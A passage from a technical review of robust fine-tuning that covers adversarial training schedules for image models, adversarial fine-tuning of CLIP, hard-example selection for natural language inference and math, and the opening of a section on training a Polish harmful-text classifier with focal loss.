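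The variance is wrong. It adds the variance of the original sum to that of the fine-tuned addition as if the two were independent, but the addition reuses $k$ of the same features. Doubling a feature's weight multiplies its variance by four, not two. The $k$ changed features therefore contribute $4/d^2$ each and the other $d-k$ contribute $1/d^2$ each, for a total of $(d+3k)/d^2$. The correct bound is

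$$\eta \ge 2.33\,\frac{\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k} .$$

With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ must be at least 0.0233 before fine-tuning. For full fine-tuning, the published formula lowers this to 0.0165, while the corrected one gives 0.0233 again. The threshold must be 0.0233 in both cases because doubling every weight doubles the score without changing its sign, so the classifier makes the same predictions. When only some of the weights change, the requirement rises slightly, reaching a maximum increase of 6% when a third of them change. The derivation also assumes that $k$ is much smaller than $d$ before it sets them equal.

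Even with the right variance, the model would not show that one method is more vulnerable than another. The value of $\eta$ is a property of the data, so fine-tuning cannot change it. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by $\eta$ against the label brings the mean score to zero for any $k$. The measurements do not depend on this argument and are still valid, but they no longer have a theoretical explanation.

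### Adversarial training as fine-tuning

Adversarial training changes what the model minimises. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial fine-tuning lowers the loss on the worst version of each image within the attack budget $\epsilon$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

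The condition under the maximum means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so training alternates between two approximate steps:

1. The inner attack holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for a harmful $\delta$ with a few steps of PGD.
2. The outer update holds $\delta$ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on $x+\delta$, with the original label.

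A toy classifier with two pixels illustrates one round of adversarial training. The log-odds of the correct class are $2x_1 - x_2$, so the image (0.5, 0.2) has log-odds of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37. If an attack can change each pixel by at most 0.1, the worst change lowers the first pixel to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.3, which reduces the log-odds to 0.5 and increases the loss to 0.47. One gradient step on the attacked image, at a learning rate of 1, moves the weights from (2, −1) to (2.15, −0.89). The same step on the clean image would move them to (2.16, −0.94). An attack can shift the log-odds by at most 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the next attack can shift them slightly less after training on the attacked image than after training on the clean one.

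When a training image comes up again, the attack is rerun against the updated weights, so the examples remain hard as the model improves. ImageNet-A, by contrast, is a fixed collection chosen once with an older network. Rerunning the attack adds computation because every attack step needs its own gradient through the whole network.

### Raising the attack budget gradually

Most pretrained models available to developers have had no adversarial training. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning such a model with a robust objective from the start can stop it from learning its new task. Earlier methods had avoided this problem by starting from robust models. One of them, RoLi, resembles LP+FT but uses adversarial examples in both stages. Its developers had found that an adversarially trained probe fails badly on ordinary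 pretrained features.

Ngnawé and colleagues first fine-tuned two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, with constant budgets between 1/255 and 9/255. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, even the smallest budget lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. It also delayed learning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised validation accuracy from the first epoch (one pass through the data). In 50-epoch runs at 4/255, accuracy began to rise at around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Longer delays were associated with worse final models, with an absolute correlation above 0.9.

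Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, multiplies the target budget by a factor that depends on the epoch $t$:

$$\alpha(t) = \min\left\{1,\; \max\left\{0,\; \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right\}\right\}.$$

They set $T_1$ to 12 and $T_2$ to 37. The model fine-tunes on clean images until epoch 12, trains against a steadily stronger attack until epoch 37, and trains against the full attack budget for the remaining epochs. With a target of 4/255, the budget at epoch 20 is 8/25 of that, or about 1.3/255. They chose 12 because Swin needed 11 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning to come close to its final accuracy on the aircraft, their most difficult case.

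The main experiments covered six pretrained models and five datasets: Caltech-256, CUB-200, Stanford Dogs, Stanford Cars and FGVC-Aircraft, whose labels are aircraft variants. The attack was APGD, a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under an attack with the target budget.

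| Dataset | 4/255, constant | 4/255, scheduled | 8/255, constant | 8/255, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 1.6% / 1.5% | 75.0% / 28.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 69.6% / 43.2% | 88.9% / 57.7% | 5.3% / 2.6% | 85.6% / 35.9% |
| CUB-200 | 76.3% / 47.1% | 85.2% / 45.0% | 5.0% / 2.3% | 80.7% / 24.3% |
| Caltech-256 | 83.3% / 61.5% | 89.4% / 61.5% | 59.9% / 34.0% | 85.0% / 41.8% |
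| Stanford Dogs | 68.9% / 31.6% | 78.4% / 26.3% | 27.3% / 7.7% | 68.9% / 9.8% |

The schedule fixed the runs that had failed. With a constant budget of 8/255, ConvNeXt's accuracy on the 100 aircraft classes was barely above the 1% expected from guessing, but the schedule raised it to 75%. The largest gain was on the cars at 4/255, where a ConvNeXt with CLIP pretraining went from 2.8% to 90.9% clean accuracy and from 1.6% to 74.1% under attack.

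The schedule gave higher clean accuracy than the constant budget in all 30 combinations of model and dataset, at both budgets, but it involved a trade-off where the constant budget already worked. The constant budget gave higher accuracy under attack in 9 of the 30 combinations at 4/255 and, by the published table, in 3 at 8/255 (the text implies 2). On Stanford Dogs at 4/255, the schedule raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 9.5 points on clean images and lowered it by 5.3 under attack.

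Ngnawé and colleagues summarise such cases with expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target. The schedule scored higher on this measure every time, including for ConvNeXt on the dogs (53.2% versus 50.6%). The average includes accuracy against weak attacks, which makes sense if disturbances vary in strength. But an attacker who can use the full budget has no reason to use less, and against that attacker the constant budget is still better for the dogs.

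The comparison otherwise favored the constant budget, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the constant runs and reused those values with the schedule. They also attacked eight of the Swin models with AutoAttack. The four trained with the schedule scored at most 1.2 points lower than they had under APGD, so their measured robustness does not seem to result from a weak attack.

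### Why the increase must be gradual

Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests that the schedule might work like a linear probe, by training the randomly initialized head before the difficult part begins. However, the results for Swin on Stanford Cars, with a target of 4/255, are evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

| First epoch with an attack | Epoch at full budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
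|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (constant) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 (standard) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

One model trained on clean images and then switched to the full perturbation budget at epoch 12. By then its head was well trained and its features had adapted to the cars, but its accuracy collapsed and never recovered. A model whose budget increased gradually from the first epoch, with no clean stage, reached 82.3%. Raising the budget gradually therefore matters more than starting with clean images. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can point in opposite directions near an ordinary pretrained model. In their runs, clean fine-tuning did raise the adversarial loss, and the scheduled increase in the budget then lowered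 it while raising the clean loss only slightly.

When the budget was chosen at random for each epoch, between zero and 4/255, Swin reached only 30.1% clean accuracy on the aircraft, compared with 73.8% with the schedule, probably because some strong attacks came early. The standard schedule isn't the best for every purpose. On the cars, increasing the budget between epochs 5 and 25 instead raised accuracy under attack by 5.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. These are mostly single runs, and the constant baseline for this model and dataset varies between tables (31.9% under attack here, 29.7% in the main results), so differences of a point or two mean little.

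Robust pretraining still has a clear advantage when available. A ConvNeXt already adversarially trained on ImageNet reached 78.3% clean accuracy on the aircraft and 62.0% under attack with a constant budget of 4/255. The ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule matched its clean accuracy but was 24 points less accurate under attack. Applying the schedule to the robust model lowered its accuracy under attack to 49.7%. The schedule's initial clean stage probably caused this drop, since Li and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning quickly erodes robustness.

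### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Developers use CLIP on classes it wasn't specifically trained on, so they want to make it robust with a single fine-tuning and keep its zero-shot accuracy across tasks. The standard method, TeCoA, adversarially perturbs ImageNet images and fine-tunes the image encoder to match each perturbed image with a caption naming its class. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that this differs too much from CLIP's pretraining, which matched varied web images with the text that accompanied them.

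Their method, AdvFLYP, returns to that kind of training. It takes a million image-text pairs from the web and perturbs all the images in a batch together to make them match their texts as poorly as possible. It then updates the image encoder to restore the matches, leaving the text encoder frozen. The full version adds two penalties, one on the features and one on the predicted match probabilities, to keep the encoder's response to an attacked image close to both its response to the clean image and the original CLIP's response.

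Xing and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested it on 14 other datasets with the same budget. PMG-AFT is TeCoA with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. FARE needs no labels because it perturbs an image to move its features away from those of the clean image, then trains the encoder to bring them back.

| Model | Average clean accuracy | Average under AutoAttack |
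|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP, no penalties | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP, feature penalty only | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Every method lost zero-shot accuracy. On average, TeCoA lost 10.7 points and the full AdvFLYP lost 6.2. FARE lost only 2.6 but gained much less robustness. The losses varied widely between tasks. The full AdvFLYP lost less than two points on Caltech-101 but about 14 on both food photographs and satellite images. Its protection also weakened against perturbations larger than the training budget, with accuracy under AutoAttack falling to 20.4% at 2/255 and 4.0% at 4/255.

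The feature penalty recovered more than three points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness, which suggests that feature distortion causes part of the drop in accuracy here too. The web data also seem to matter more than the matching loss. When Xing and colleagues used that loss on ImageNet with the usual class captions, the results were no better than TeCoA's.

However, training on web images did not solve the problem of distribution shift. Xing and colleagues also compared clean accuracy on ImageNet and four of its variants.

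| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.8% | 65.1% | 29.7% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 61.7% | 59.9% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 21.5% |
| AdvFLYP, both penalties | 52.4% | 60.4% | 13.3% | 37.1% | 22.4% |

Fine-tuning on ImageNet with PMG-AFT raised accuracy there by two points but lowered it on all four variants, the usual pattern of in-distribution gain and out-of-distribution loss. PMG-AFT lost an average of nine points across the variants, and AdvFLYP's average loss was less than one point smaller. Both methods more than halved accuracy on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are hard without any perturbation, so training on computed hard examples evidently did not prepare the models for natural ones. The comparison lacks a CLIP model fine-tuned on the same data without attacks, so it does not show how much of the loss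 the attacks caused.

Two other methods are designed to control the trade-off directly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) gives harder adversarial examples more weight in the loss, to raise robustness while keeping clean accuracy. *LORE* (2025) treats fine-tuning as a constrained optimization problem, with one parameter that sets the balance between clean performance and robustness.

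An adversarial example for CLIP is also hard only relative to a caption. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked pictures of six kinds of animal by lowering their similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The attack always succeeded by that measure, but only 64.8% of the pictures also became less similar to fuller descriptions of the animal written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore lower the average similarity to five descriptions instead. Across 15 datasets, this raised accuracy under PGD to 35.4%, from 31.5% with TGA-ZSR, the earlier method whose loss they build on. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only from 28.9% to 30.1%.

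Their clean accuracy of 55.3% is higher than the 52.7% listed for CLIP, but that figure is for a CLIP model already fine-tuned on clean images from Tiny-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. The comparison therefore does not show the loss in accuracy relative to the original model, which scored 62.0% on Xing and colleagues' largely overlapping set of tasks.

The two studies also disagree about TGA-ZSR. Xing and colleagues trained it on ImageNet and measured 37.9% accuracy under PGD but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, which would mean that the model appeared robust almost entirely because PGD is the weaker attack. Zhang and colleagues trained it on Tiny-ImageNet and report 28.9% under AutoAttack. The difference in training data seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and neither study's results show which evaluation is right.

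## Harder training examples for language inference

An attack on an image can change every pixel slightly without changing what the picture shows, but changing one word in a sentence can reverse its meaning. Researchers who want hard text examples therefore usually select existing ones or write new ones. Many of them have worked on natural language inference (NLI), where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

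Suppose the premise is "A choir is singing in a church." The hypothesis "People are singing" is labeled entailment, because the premise makes it true. "The church is silent" is a contradiction. "The church has cracks in its ceiling" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise. SNLI, the main training set in the experiments below, contains about 550,000 such pairs.

### Dataset cartography

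Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, sorted training examples by how a model's predictions for them change during fine-tuning. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to the correct label. From these records they computed two numbers for every example, its confidence $\mu$ and its variability $\sigma$:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}.$$

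The table shows invented values for the three kinds of example that Swayamdipta and colleagues distinguish.

| Kind of example | Probability of the right label after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.85, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

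"Ambiguous" here means that the model's predicted probability keeps changing from one training pass to the next. This is different from high entropy. If the probability stayed at 0.5 after every pass, the model would be very uncertain, but the variability would be zero.

Swayamdipta and colleagues then fine-tuned fresh copies of RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model from 2019, on one third of the data at a time. They tested the models on new pairs from the same source and on NLI Diagnostics, an independent set of pairs that test particular linguistic skills. The figures are the best of three runs.

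| Training examples | SNLI | Diagnostics, after SNLI | MultiNLI | Diagnostics, after MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.0% | 61.8% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| Random third | 91.3% | 60.4% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| Hardest to learn | 91.8% | 62.0% | 89.5% | 65.3% |
| Most ambiguous | 92.2% | 63.5% | 90.1% | 66.9% |

Training on only the most ambiguous third of the examples raised out-of-distribution accuracy by almost two points over training on all of them, with practically no loss of in-distribution accuracy. Training on the hardest third gave a much smaller out-of-distribution gain.

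The model also needed some easy examples. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills a blank with one of two nouns, training on the most ambiguous 17% of the data left accuracy at chance, although a random 17% was enough for the model to learn. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones, training succeeded and in-distribution accuracy was higher than with the random selection. Ngnawé and colleagues saw a similar failure in image models trained against strong attacks from the first epoch.

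Wrong labels explain part of the weaker result for hard-to-learn examples. Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the WinoGrande labels and found that confidence dropped for those examples. They then trained a simple classifier to detect label errors from confidence alone. A similar classifier flagged about 15,000 SNLI pairs. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels, they judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of the unflagged pairs.

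The benefit of ambiguous examples also depends on which model selects them. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) fine-tuned a newer model, DeBERTaV3-Large, on MultiNLI and tested it on Adversarial NLI (ANLI). People wrote the ANLI pairs over three rounds, trying to make existing models fail.

| Model that selected the ambiguous third | MultiNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, all data | 91.2% | 49.0% |
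| DeBERTaV3-Large itself | 90.9% | 49.0% |
| BERT-Large | 89.4% | 51.8% |
| ELECTRA-Small | 90.8% | 42.6% |

Examples that were ambiguous for the newer model did not improve OOD performance. Those selected using the older BERT-Large raised the ANLI score by 2.8 points but lowered the MultiNLI score by 1.8 points, a trade-off that was hardly visible in the 2020 results. Du and colleagues suggest that less capable models identify difficult examples better because they memorise less of the training data. ELECTRA-Small, however, seems to have been too weak to do this.

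### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

Dataset cartography requires the model's probabilities after every pass through the training data. Companies that sell access to closed models usually let customers upload examples for fine-tuning but not inspect or alter the training process. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) therefore changed only the training examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Cohere's Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which cost about five dollars per run for GPT-4o-mini. Most of their results are averages over five runs.

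They tested each model on eleven OOD sets and split these into two groups. The harder group contains every set on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%:

- The three rounds of ANLI.
- WANLI, whose pairs build on difficult training examples.
- COPA-NLI, which asks which of two causes or effects is more likely.
- INLI-I, which tests implied meaning. One premise describes neighbours whispering about a woman who drops litter on her lawn, and the hypothesis that they dislike her neglect of the property counts as entailed.

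The easier group contains two MultiNLI sets, fact-checking pairs from FEVER, science questions from SciTail, and INLI pairs that don't depend on implied meaning. The tables below give the average accuracy for each group.

| Model | SNLI | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
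| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before fine-tuning | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning raised SNLI accuracy by 7 to 10 points and lowered accuracy on the harder sets by 5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for Gemini. Gemini's largest loss was on implied meaning, where its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 58.8%. Training set size made little difference on the harder sets, where GPT-4o-mini scored 59.7% after training on 5,000 pairs and 59.6% after 20,000.

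However, the comparison changes more than the weights. Stacey and colleagues prompted the untuned model with three solved examples that included written-out reasoning, but they did not train the fine-tuned models to reason before answering. Some of the drop on the harder sets may therefore come from skipping the reasoning rather than from damage to what the model had learned. The study lacks a control for this, such as an untuned model that answers without reasoning. Comparisons between training sets are unaffected because all the fine-tuned models answered in the same way.

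Even after this drop, the closed models scored much higher than the kind of model that earlier NLI research had used. DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, reached 93.1% on SNLI but only 48.4% on the harder sets.

### Methods for choosing or writing harder pairs

Stacey and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 10,000. For each of the three labels they added up to 500 new pairs and removed the same number of old ones at random, so most methods replaced 1,500 pairs, or 15% of the set. Three methods choose from 10,000 SNLI pairs outside the original training set:

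1. Uncertainty sampling runs the fine-tuned baseline on these candidates and selects the pairs with the highest entropy. It needs the model's output probabilities, which among the three models were available only for GPT-4o-mini.
2. Difficulty-score sampling asks the model, before fine-tuning, to rate each labelled pair from 1 to 10 and selects the highest-rated ones.
3. Misclassified sampling selects pairs that the baseline gets wrong.

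A fourth method builds new pairs by joining three SNLI hypotheses that share a premise. The new pair is labeled contradiction if any of the three hypotheses contradicts the premise, neutral if none does but at least one is neutral, and entailment if all three are entailed.

In an invented example, the premise is "A woman with a violin case is waiting at a bus stop." Three possible hypotheses are "A woman is waiting" (entailment), "She is on her way to a concert" (neutral) and "She is sitting at home" (contradiction). Joining all three with "and" produces a contradiction, because one false part makes the whole statement false. The model has to check every part to find this label.

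If the last hypothesis is instead "She is on her way home, not to a concert," it is also neutral, because the premise does not say where she is going. The rule therefore labels the joined hypothesis neutral. But she cannot be both going to a concert and not going to one, so the correct label is contradiction. The rule is applied to each label separately, so it cannot detect a conflict between two neutral statements.

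Stacey and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Joining examples also makes each one more likely to contain a wrong label. If 4% of SNLI labels are wrong, as in their sample, and the errors are independent, about 12% of joined examples contain at least one wrong label. Not all of these errors change the combined label.

The remaining methods use synthetic pairs that the model itself writes before fine-tuning. In the simple version, the premise and hypothesis are one sentence each, and the prompts cover 51 kinds of text, such as song lyrics, legal contracts and orders on a submarine. A longer version has a four-sentence premise and a simple hypothesis. The complex version also includes instructions for connecting the hypothesis to several parts of the premise. One instruction is to write a hypothesis that contradicts one part and mentions something related to another. For example,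 if the premise says that a ferry leaves at nine and carries forty cars, the hypothesis could be "The ferry with room for forty cars leaves at noon."

To reduce labelling errors, Stacey and colleagues have the model label each synthetic pair eight times and keep only the pairs whose eight labels all match. For the complex data, this filter raised accuracy on the harder sets from 58.6% to 60.9%. It probably also removes some of the hardest correctly labelled pairs, because the model's repeated labels are likely to differ on those.

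### Accuracy gains and label errors

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. For the last column, one of the researchers manually checked the labels of 50 examples per method. NLI labels can be a matter of opinion, so these rates are rough.

| Training data | SNLI | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI pairs | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% | 4% |
| Random replacement | 92.6% | 59.5% | 79.2% | – |
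| Uncertainty sampling | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% | 24% |
| Difficulty-score sampling | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% | 16% |
| Misclassified sampling | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 54% |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% | – |
| Simple synthetic pairs | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% | 4% |
| Complex synthetic pairs | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% | 12% |

Uncertainty sampling had the best result on the harder sets, 1.5 points above the baseline, although about a quarter of its selected pairs had wrong labels. Misclassified sampling selected the most difficult pairs, rated 5.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.3 for uncertainty sampling and 3.8 for ordinary SNLI pairs. More than half of its labels were wrong, and it brought no improvement.

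The methods probably also differed in how many pairs they replaced. The baseline misclassifies about 7.5% of new SNLI pairs, so it probably made about 750 mistakes on the 10,000 candidates. If 54% of those pairs were mislabelled, roughly 350 would be both hard and correctly labelled. Uncertainty sampling added 1,500 pairs, about 1,140 of them correctly labelled. Misclassified sampling may therefore have failed partly because it supplied too few useful examples.

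Stacey and colleagues tried to filter out wrong labels by restricting uncertainty sampling to pairs that the baseline had classified correctly. Accuracy on the harder sets fell to 59.5%, the same as with random replacement, presumably because the restriction also removed the more difficult pairs. Replacing more of the training set did not help either. Accuracy was 59.4% when uncertain pairs made up 30% of the set and 60.2% when they made up 45%.

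Uncertainty sampling raised COPA-NLI accuracy from 56.2% to 63.7%, but the average gain on the other five harder test sets was only about 0.2 points. Most of the gain from joined hypotheses also came from COPA-NLI. The COPA-NLI task is unlike ordinary NLI and has only two possible answers, so a model could improve on it without getting better at inference in general.

Uncertainty sampling gave a better result in a second experiment, where Stacey and colleagues trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. It raised average accuracy on the harder sets from 56.8% to 58.2%. Accuracy on COPA-NLI stayed at chance, while accuracy on all three rounds of ANLI and the implied-meaning set improved by about two points each.

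Random variation between runs matters for these small differences. With five runs, Stacey and colleagues found no significant gains on the harder sets from selecting or joining existing pairs (two-tailed bootstrap test, $p < 0.05$). When they repeated the comparison for uncertainty sampling with 20 runs, the method significantly raised accuracy, from 59.6% to 60.5%. This gain was smaller than the first estimate, and most of it again came from COPA-NLI.

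### Simple and complex synthetic data

Simple synthetic pairs raised accuracy on the easier OOD sets by 3.7 points, enough to restore the level from before fine-tuning. The gain probably came from the pairs' variety of topics and styles. SNLI comes from a single kind of text, and when Stacey and colleagues trained on MultiNLI, which covers several, the simple pairs no longer helped. Difficulty cannot explain the gain, because the researchers rated the simple pairs easier than SNLI (3.4 compared with 3.8).

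Matching the synthetic pairs' topics to a test set did not improve accuracy further. Pairs written to match the kinds of text in one MultiNLI test set gave 87.8% accuracy on that set, compared with 87.9% for the general simple pairs. By contrast, Qu and Xie's image augmentations worked best when they imitated the expected distribution shift.

On the harder sets, the effect of synthetic data depended on its complexity and on the model.

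| Model and training data | Harder OOD sets | Easier OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI only | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple synthetic pairs | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, complex synthetic pairs | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SNLI only | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple synthetic pairs | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, complex synthetic pairs | 68.7% | 83.5% |
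| Command R, SNLI only | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| Command R, simple synthetic pairs | 56.5% | 83.6% |
| Command R, complex synthetic pairs | 58.2% | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning on simple pairs lowered accuracy on the harder sets for all three models. Complex pairs raised it for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and both gains were significant with five runs. Command R's accuracy stayed below the baseline with complex pairs, but it fell less than with simple ones. Because Command R was slow at labelling, it was trained on pairs that GPT-4o-mini had written. The other two models may have benefited from learning from their own output. Command R may also respond differently to fine-tuning.

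For GPT-4o-mini, the gain from complex pairs came almost entirely from ANLI, where accuracy rose by two to three points in each round. Accuracy on COPA-NLI did not improve. So the two most successful methods helped with different kinds of difficulty. Training on both kinds of example might work better than training on either alone, but Stacey and colleagues did not test this.

No method restored GPT-4o-mini or Gemini to the accuracy it had on the harder sets before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini started at 64.8%, lost 5.1 points after fine-tuning and regained at most 1.5, ending at 61.1%. Gemini started at 76.9%, lost 11 points and regained 2.8, ending at 68.7%. Stacey and colleagues do not report Command R's accuracy before fine-tuning. A developer who cares mainly about unfamiliar and difficult inputs would therefore do better to leave GPT-4o-mini and Gemini untuned and prompt them with a few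 worked examples.

### Difficulty-based training on other tasks

Stacey and colleagues also tried uncertainty sampling on math word problems, using seven other problem sets as OOD tests. Replacing 15% of the training problems raised average OOD accuracy only from 19.1% to 19.3%. Replacing half raised it to 19.9% but lowered ID accuracy by 0.3 points. They suggest that more problems had to be replaced because the original ones varied less in complexity.

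*Advancing Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports larger benefits from hard problems, which it defines as those with solutions of eight or more steps. Easy problems take one to three steps. After supervised fine-tuning, accuracy changed as follows.

| Training problems | Gain on easy test problems | Gain on hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.7 points | 2.1 points |
| Hard | 9.5 points | 2.0 points |

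Training on hard problems gave an extra improvement on easy test problems but not on hard ones. A long solution contains many simple steps, which could explain why it teaches a model to solve short problems.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer between difficulty levels. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing. If a model has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $\beta$, the probability of a correct answer is

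$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 1 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. The method chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers, so a question counts as hard when even strong models tend to miss it.

Kordi and colleagues divided each of six benchmarks, including the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH, into ten levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the training and test levels grew further apart, and models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception, with moderate transfer for Qwen models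 but hardly any for Llama models.

The two studies may disagree because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that the number of solution steps correlated with their difficulty measure at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of problems with many solution steps can therefore include many that language models solve easily. Kordi and colleagues also used very small training sets, which may have limited how much any model could learn. GSM8K supplied 1,319 questions, or about 130 per level.

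The clearest evidence against training on hard examples alone comes from models that process both images and text. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, asked Qwen2.5-VL to answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They fine-tuned the model on each group separately, using the same number of questions each time. The table shows how accurately the larger model, with seven billion parameters, named the objects in pictures.

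| Fine-tuning data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on hard pictures raised in-distribution accuracy by about as much as training on medium ones, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and by 6 on the naturally hard photographs of ImageNet-A. Hard examples did much less damage when the task was to locate an object from a description, changing accuracy on the two out-of-distribution sets by +0.4 and −1.0 points.

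The two studies use "hard" for different examples, so this result does not necessarily contradict the NLI results. Uncertainty sampling selects pairs for which the model's predictions have high entropy, and these are closer to Lu and colleagues' medium group. Their hard group is closer to the examples chosen by misclassified sampling, and it would also include any mislabeled pictures. The proportions differ too. Stacey and colleagues replaced only 15% of an ordinary training set in their main experiments, while Lu and colleagues used only hard examples in that condition.

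## Hard examples in the safety training of language models

Harder sentence pairs help a language-inference model if they raise its accuracy on unfamiliar text. Safety training, however, aims both to catch disguised harmful text and to leave harmless text alone, and these goals can conflict. Developers use hard examples for both goals. Some use them to train safety classifiers, also called guard models, which label text as harmful or harmless. Others use them to train the chat model itself to refuse harmful requests.

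### A classifier for harmful Polish text

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) fine-tuned a Polish language model with 124 million parameters to flag five categories of text: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. A text can fall into several categories or none. Most of the training texts are statements, whereas the out-of-distribution (OOD) test set, Gadzi Język, contains 520 prompts that instruct a chatbot to do something harmful.

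They trained the classifier with focal loss, which gives hard examples more weight. If the model assigns probability $p_y$ to the correct answer, the loss is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\,\ln p_y .$$

Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the ordinary loss, and the main version used 1.5. If the correct answers for two texts get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, their ordinary losses are 0.05 and 0.60, so the harder text contributes about 12 times as much. Focal loss with $\gamma$ at 1.5 reduces these losses to 0.0006 and 0.18, so the harder text contributes about 315 times as much. This keeps the many easy texts from dominating training. For example, only about 5% of the training texts concern self-harm, and most of the others are easy negatives for that category.

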